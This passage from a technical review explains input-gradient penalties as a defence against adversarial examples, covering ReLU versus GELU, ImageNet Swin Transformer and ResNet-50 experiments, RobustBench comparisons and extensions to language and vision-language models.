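| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| 1.01 | 1.02 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 1.10 | 1.21 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.11 |

The ReLU penalty jumps from 0 to 1 as w passes 1. Its gradient with respect to the bias is zero on both sides of the jump, although a slightly higher bias would also switch the unit on. With GELU, the penalty rises smoothly and its gradient with respect to the bias is nonzero. This gradient comes entirely from the σ″ term, which vanishes for ReLU.

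Varga and colleagues knew about the jumps but saw no training problems they could attribute to them. They guessed that a single update switches few units on or off for a given input, so the penalty is nearly continuous in practice. Etmann examined the jumps in a small ReLU network fitted to a sine curve by varying one weight and one bias. The gradient of the penalty jumped for a single input, but when it was averaged over a batch of 256 inputs, the jumps were so small and close together that the curve looked almost smooth. Etmann concluded that training on batches largely removes the problem.

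Averaging over inputs does not fully remove the problem. Suppose the inputs of the ReLU unit are spread evenly between 0 and 2. With b = −1, the average penalty near w = 1 is w² − w/2, a smooth function whose slope at w = 1 is 1.5. Backpropagation returns 1 instead, because it averages the gradients for the separate inputs, each of which leaves out the jump. For the bias it returns 0, although the true slope is 0.5. These errors may do little harm while the penalty is weak compared with the ordinary loss, which would fit what Varga and colleagues saw.

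### The ImageNet experiment

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues minimised

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/s) ‖∇ₓL‖₁, with ε = 4/255 and s = 0.225.

The constant s appears because the network receives pixel values divided by 0.225, so a change of ε in a pixel changes the network's input by ε/s. By the dual-norm formula, (ε/s)‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the largest first-order increase in the loss that an ℓ∞ attack of size 4/255 can cause. The penalty's weight is 1.5 times that of the loss, so the whole objective is proportional to the first-order estimate of the loss under an attack of size 6/255. The norm is not squared, unlike in the 1991 penalty.

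The main network was a base-size Swin Transformer, an image transformer that computes attention within small windows and uses GELU. Starting from a normally trained network cut the penalised training from 300 epochs (passes through the data) to 100, which took about a week on eight GPUs. The penalised network was trained without adversarial examples, while the comparison network started from the same weights and was trained on adversarial examples from three-step PGD. The table gives percentage accuracy, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

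| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

The penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy in 63% of the time per batch, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The two methods are almost equal at the smaller perturbation sizes, but the adversarially trained network was trained against attacks of size 4/255, and one trained against weaker attacks might have done better there. Finlay and Oberman's best ImageNet network had 47% top-5 accuracy at 2/255. The Swin Transformer had 66% at the same size on the stricter top-1 measure, though the networks and attacks differ.

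For larger attacks, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used PGD with 100 steps, because AutoAttack takes too much computation to run at many attack sizes. The accuracy gap between the penalised and adversarially trained networks widened as ε grew but stayed below 10 percentage points up to 32/255, where both were close to 0%. Below 12/255, the penalised network's accuracy was still about 100 times the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

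To study the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy, they continued training for 30 epochs with other weights, keeping the sum of the two weights at 2. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, which lowered the loss's weight from 0.8 to 0.6, increased robust accuracy to 52.48%, the highest they found, and reduced clean accuracy to about 76.2%.

They also checked for gradient masking beyond the safeguards in AutoAttack. Doubling the steps in all its attacks except Square Attack raised the success rate by only 0.02 points. The penalised network had 63.59% accuracy on adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% under a white-box PGD attack with 100 steps. The white-box attack was stronger, as expected when gradients are informative.

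Single-step adversarial training needs only four passes through the network per batch, while Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five for their penalty and eight for three-step PGD. But on the Swin Transformer it led to catastrophic overfitting. At epoch 57, the network's accuracy was 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Just before the collapse, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised network, whose training never collapsed.

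### Replacing ReLU in a ResNet-50

A Swin Transformer differs from the older networks in many ways, so its success alone does not show that the activation matters. To isolate the activation's effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or with SiLU, which computes z/(1 + exp(−z)). The replacement reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they first fine-tuned every version, including the one with ReLU, for three epochs. They then trained two copies of each version for 50 epochs, one with the gradient penalty and the other with three-step PGD.

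Batch normalisation used fixed statistics throughout, so it did not confound the comparison, and the images in a batch could not affect one another's input gradients. The table gives percentage accuracy, with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
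| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU adds 1 point of robust accuracy under adversarial training and 23 points under the gradient penalty. With either smooth activation, the penalty comes within 3 points of adversarial training in robust accuracy and gives slightly higher clean accuracy.

This comparison shows that, with this recipe and penalty weight, whether training succeeds depends on the activation. ReLU networks can still benefit from a gradient penalty, since weaker penalties had already made some of them more robust to smaller attacks. A lower penalty weight or learning rate might have prevented the fall to 16.94% clean accuracy, though perhaps without giving robustness at 4/255.

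Training networks with smooth activations also required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low starting learning rate of 0.00001. With a non-adaptive optimiser or a higher starting rate, accuracy crashed. This is probably because the input gradient has to shrink so much. On the Swin Transformer, its average ℓ2 norm was 28.7 after ordinary training and 0.31 after training with the penalty, so the penalty starts almost 100 times as large as it ends. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the parameter gradient's size, which stops a huge penalty from causing a huge step. For the Swin Transformer, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also halved the learning rate of the adversarial recipe and raised the penalty's weight gradually over the first five epochs. They suggest that unsuitable optimisers may be another reason earlier attempts gave disappointing results.

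They attribute ReLU's failure to the penalty not being differentiable, which means a gradient step isn't guaranteed to lower it. The fall in clean accuracy supports this kind of explanation over gradient masking. If the ReLU network had only moved its steep parts a short distance away from the images, it would have stayed accurate on clean images and failed only under attack.

The calculation for a single unit suggests a more specific cause, which is that backpropagation leaves out the effect of units switching on and off. This would also explain why ReLU does so little harm to adversarial training. Adversarial training minimises the loss on an attacked image, and that loss is continuous in the weights with any activation. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, because the experiment did not measure the missing part of the gradient or try activations sharper than GELU but smoother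 than ReLU. Finite-difference penalties would be another useful test, because they compare losses at two points and so are affected by any kink between them.

Qin and colleagues got better results from CURE when they retrained it with a smooth activation, which suggests the same thing, though the new learning-rate schedule may explain part of the gain.

### The remaining gap to adversarial training

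On unperturbed validation images, the penalised and adversarially trained Swin Transformers have the same average gradient norm, 0.31. The Hessian's spectral norm, which measures curvature in the most curved direction, averages 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one, compared with about a million after ordinary training. The penalty has no curvature term, but it reduced curvature about as much as adversarial training did.

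When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved step by step from each image towards its attacked version, the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one. With random perturbations of up to 4/255, the penalised network's average squared departure from linearity was 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the adversarially trained network's 0.8 × 10⁻⁵. Finlay and Oberman's bound contains an error of this type, which a penalty at the image itself controls only indirectly. Adversarial training acts on the loss at the attacked images, where this error affects the result.

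Applying the penalty to perturbed images might therefore help, but ten more epochs with Gaussian noise on the images raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%. Starting instead from the adversarially trained network, one epoch with the penalty applied at adversarial examples gave 56.49%, slightly above the 56.12% of adversarial training. However, the network already had most of that robustness at the start, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

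The two networks also differ on images that they misclassify without any attack. The adversarially trained network has large gradients at nearly all of them, whereas the penalised one has small gradients at many. Such images already count as errors, so flattening the loss around them cannot improve robust accuracy, and some of the penalty's effect may be wasted. A third difference is that the adversarially trained network has unusually small gradients in the green colour channel. However, penalising that channel twice as heavily slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

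Within a robust network, gradient size is still a good guide to which images are vulnerable. In a published adversarially trained Swin Transformer, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient was 11 for images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 for those where it succeeded. In an ordinary ResNet-50, small gradients can be misleading. PGD failed on 0.25% of the images, and their average norm was 0.03, compared with 3,013 over all images. AutoAttack succeeded on every image, so those tiny gradients were probably a case of gradient masking.

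### Where the method stands on ImageNet

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public collection of robust networks ranked by robust accuracy. Its ImageNet table for ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 lists 29 networks. The large gradient-penalised Swin Transformer ranks 13th and the base version ranks 15th.

In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues published an outside test of these two networks and many others on one sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The next table combines both sources. All figures are percentages. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and the two robust-accuracy columns use different samples of images.

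| Network and training | Clean, RobustBench | Robust, RobustBench | Robust, Reznik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin base, gradient penalty | 77.76 | 51.56 | 53.1 |
| Swin base, adversarial | 76.16 | 56.16 | not tested |
| Swin base, adversarial with masked-image pretraining | 76.62 | 55.90 | 57.7 |
| Swin large, gradient penalty | 79.36 | 53.82 | 55.5 |
| Swin large, adversarial | 78.92 | 59.56 | 62.3 |
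| Swin large, adversarial with masked-image pretraining | 78.62 | 59.68 | 61.4 |

The outside test confirms that the penalised networks are robust. With 1,000 images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the small differences between the two columns are unsurprising. Reznik and colleagues tested the published weights and did not train new networks, so their result doesn't show how reliably the training recipe works for others.

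In the RobustBench figures, adversarial training beats the penalty on robust accuracy by 4.6 points in the base size and by 5.7 in the large size. The penalty does better on clean accuracy, where the large penalised network ranks second among the 29.

Both methods still reduce clean accuracy considerably. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average. In the experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the penalty lowered the base Swin Transformer's clean accuracy by 6.4 points and adversarial training lowered it by 7.0. Bunzel argues that papers on robustness should always report this difference, because readers can't work it out from the robust network's clean accuracy alone.

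On CIFAR-10 the penalty looks less competitive. Using a small residual network and ε = 8/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy with the penalty, and 69.81% and 42.05% with adversarial training. Their adversarial training baseline is weak, however. Croce and colleagues list a network of the same design, trained with single-step attacks, that has 83.34% clean and 43.21% robust accuracy, which is better than either of those networks on both measures. The strongest CIFAR-10 network they list, which is much larger, reaches 73.71% robust accuracy.

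Reznik and colleagues mainly asked whether robust networks categorise images as people do. They used a GAN to make 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. They then tested 17 robust networks, including the two penalised ones, none of which had been used to make the images. On average, these networks agreed with a participant's choice 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The penalised networks' input gradients look like outlines of objects, as those of adversarially trained networks do, but such gradients evidently do not guarantee that a network's category boundaries match people's.

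### Language and vision-language models

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and tokens cannot change by small amounts. But the model looks up a list of continuous numbers for each token, called its embedding, so an input-gradient penalty can act on the gradient g of the loss with respect to the embeddings. If an attacker replaces one token with another, the embedding at that position changes from e to e′, and the loss changes by g · (e′ − e) to first order.

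Suppose the earlier logistic unit, with the gradient (−1.35, 1.80), receives a token with embedding (0.2, 0.1). Replacing it with a token at (0.1, 0.3) raises the loss by 0.64, compared with the formula's estimate of 0.50. Replacing it with a token at (0.6, 0.4) leaves the loss unchanged. The attacker can use only existing tokens, whereas a penalty on the norm of g covers every direction, including those that lead to no token. Penalising g · (e′ − e) only for replacements that keep the meaning would be closer to Tangent Prop, which penalises chosen directions.

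Training usually adjusts the embeddings, so it can lower a penalty on the gradient with respect to them by enlarging them and shrinking the next layer's weights to match, without changing any prediction. Shared weights prevent this rescaling in a contractive auto-encoder. With embeddings, the penalty is meaningful only if they are frozen or held to a fixed scale. Ackermann and colleagues penalised the weight gradient in language models, not the gradient with respect to the embeddings.

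Vision-language models take images as well as text, so a penalty on the pixel gradient carries over to them without these difficulties. One defence for such models, *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), uses attacked images instead of an input-gradient penalty. Its loss combines the cross-entropy on the attacked image, a penalty when the correct class does not lead by a set margin, and a penalty on the difference between the predictions for the clean and the attacked image.

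The paper argues that the method does not mask gradients, because an attacker can differentiate through every step of the model. This rules out masking by a non-differentiable step, but not masking by saturation, which occurs in defensive distillation.
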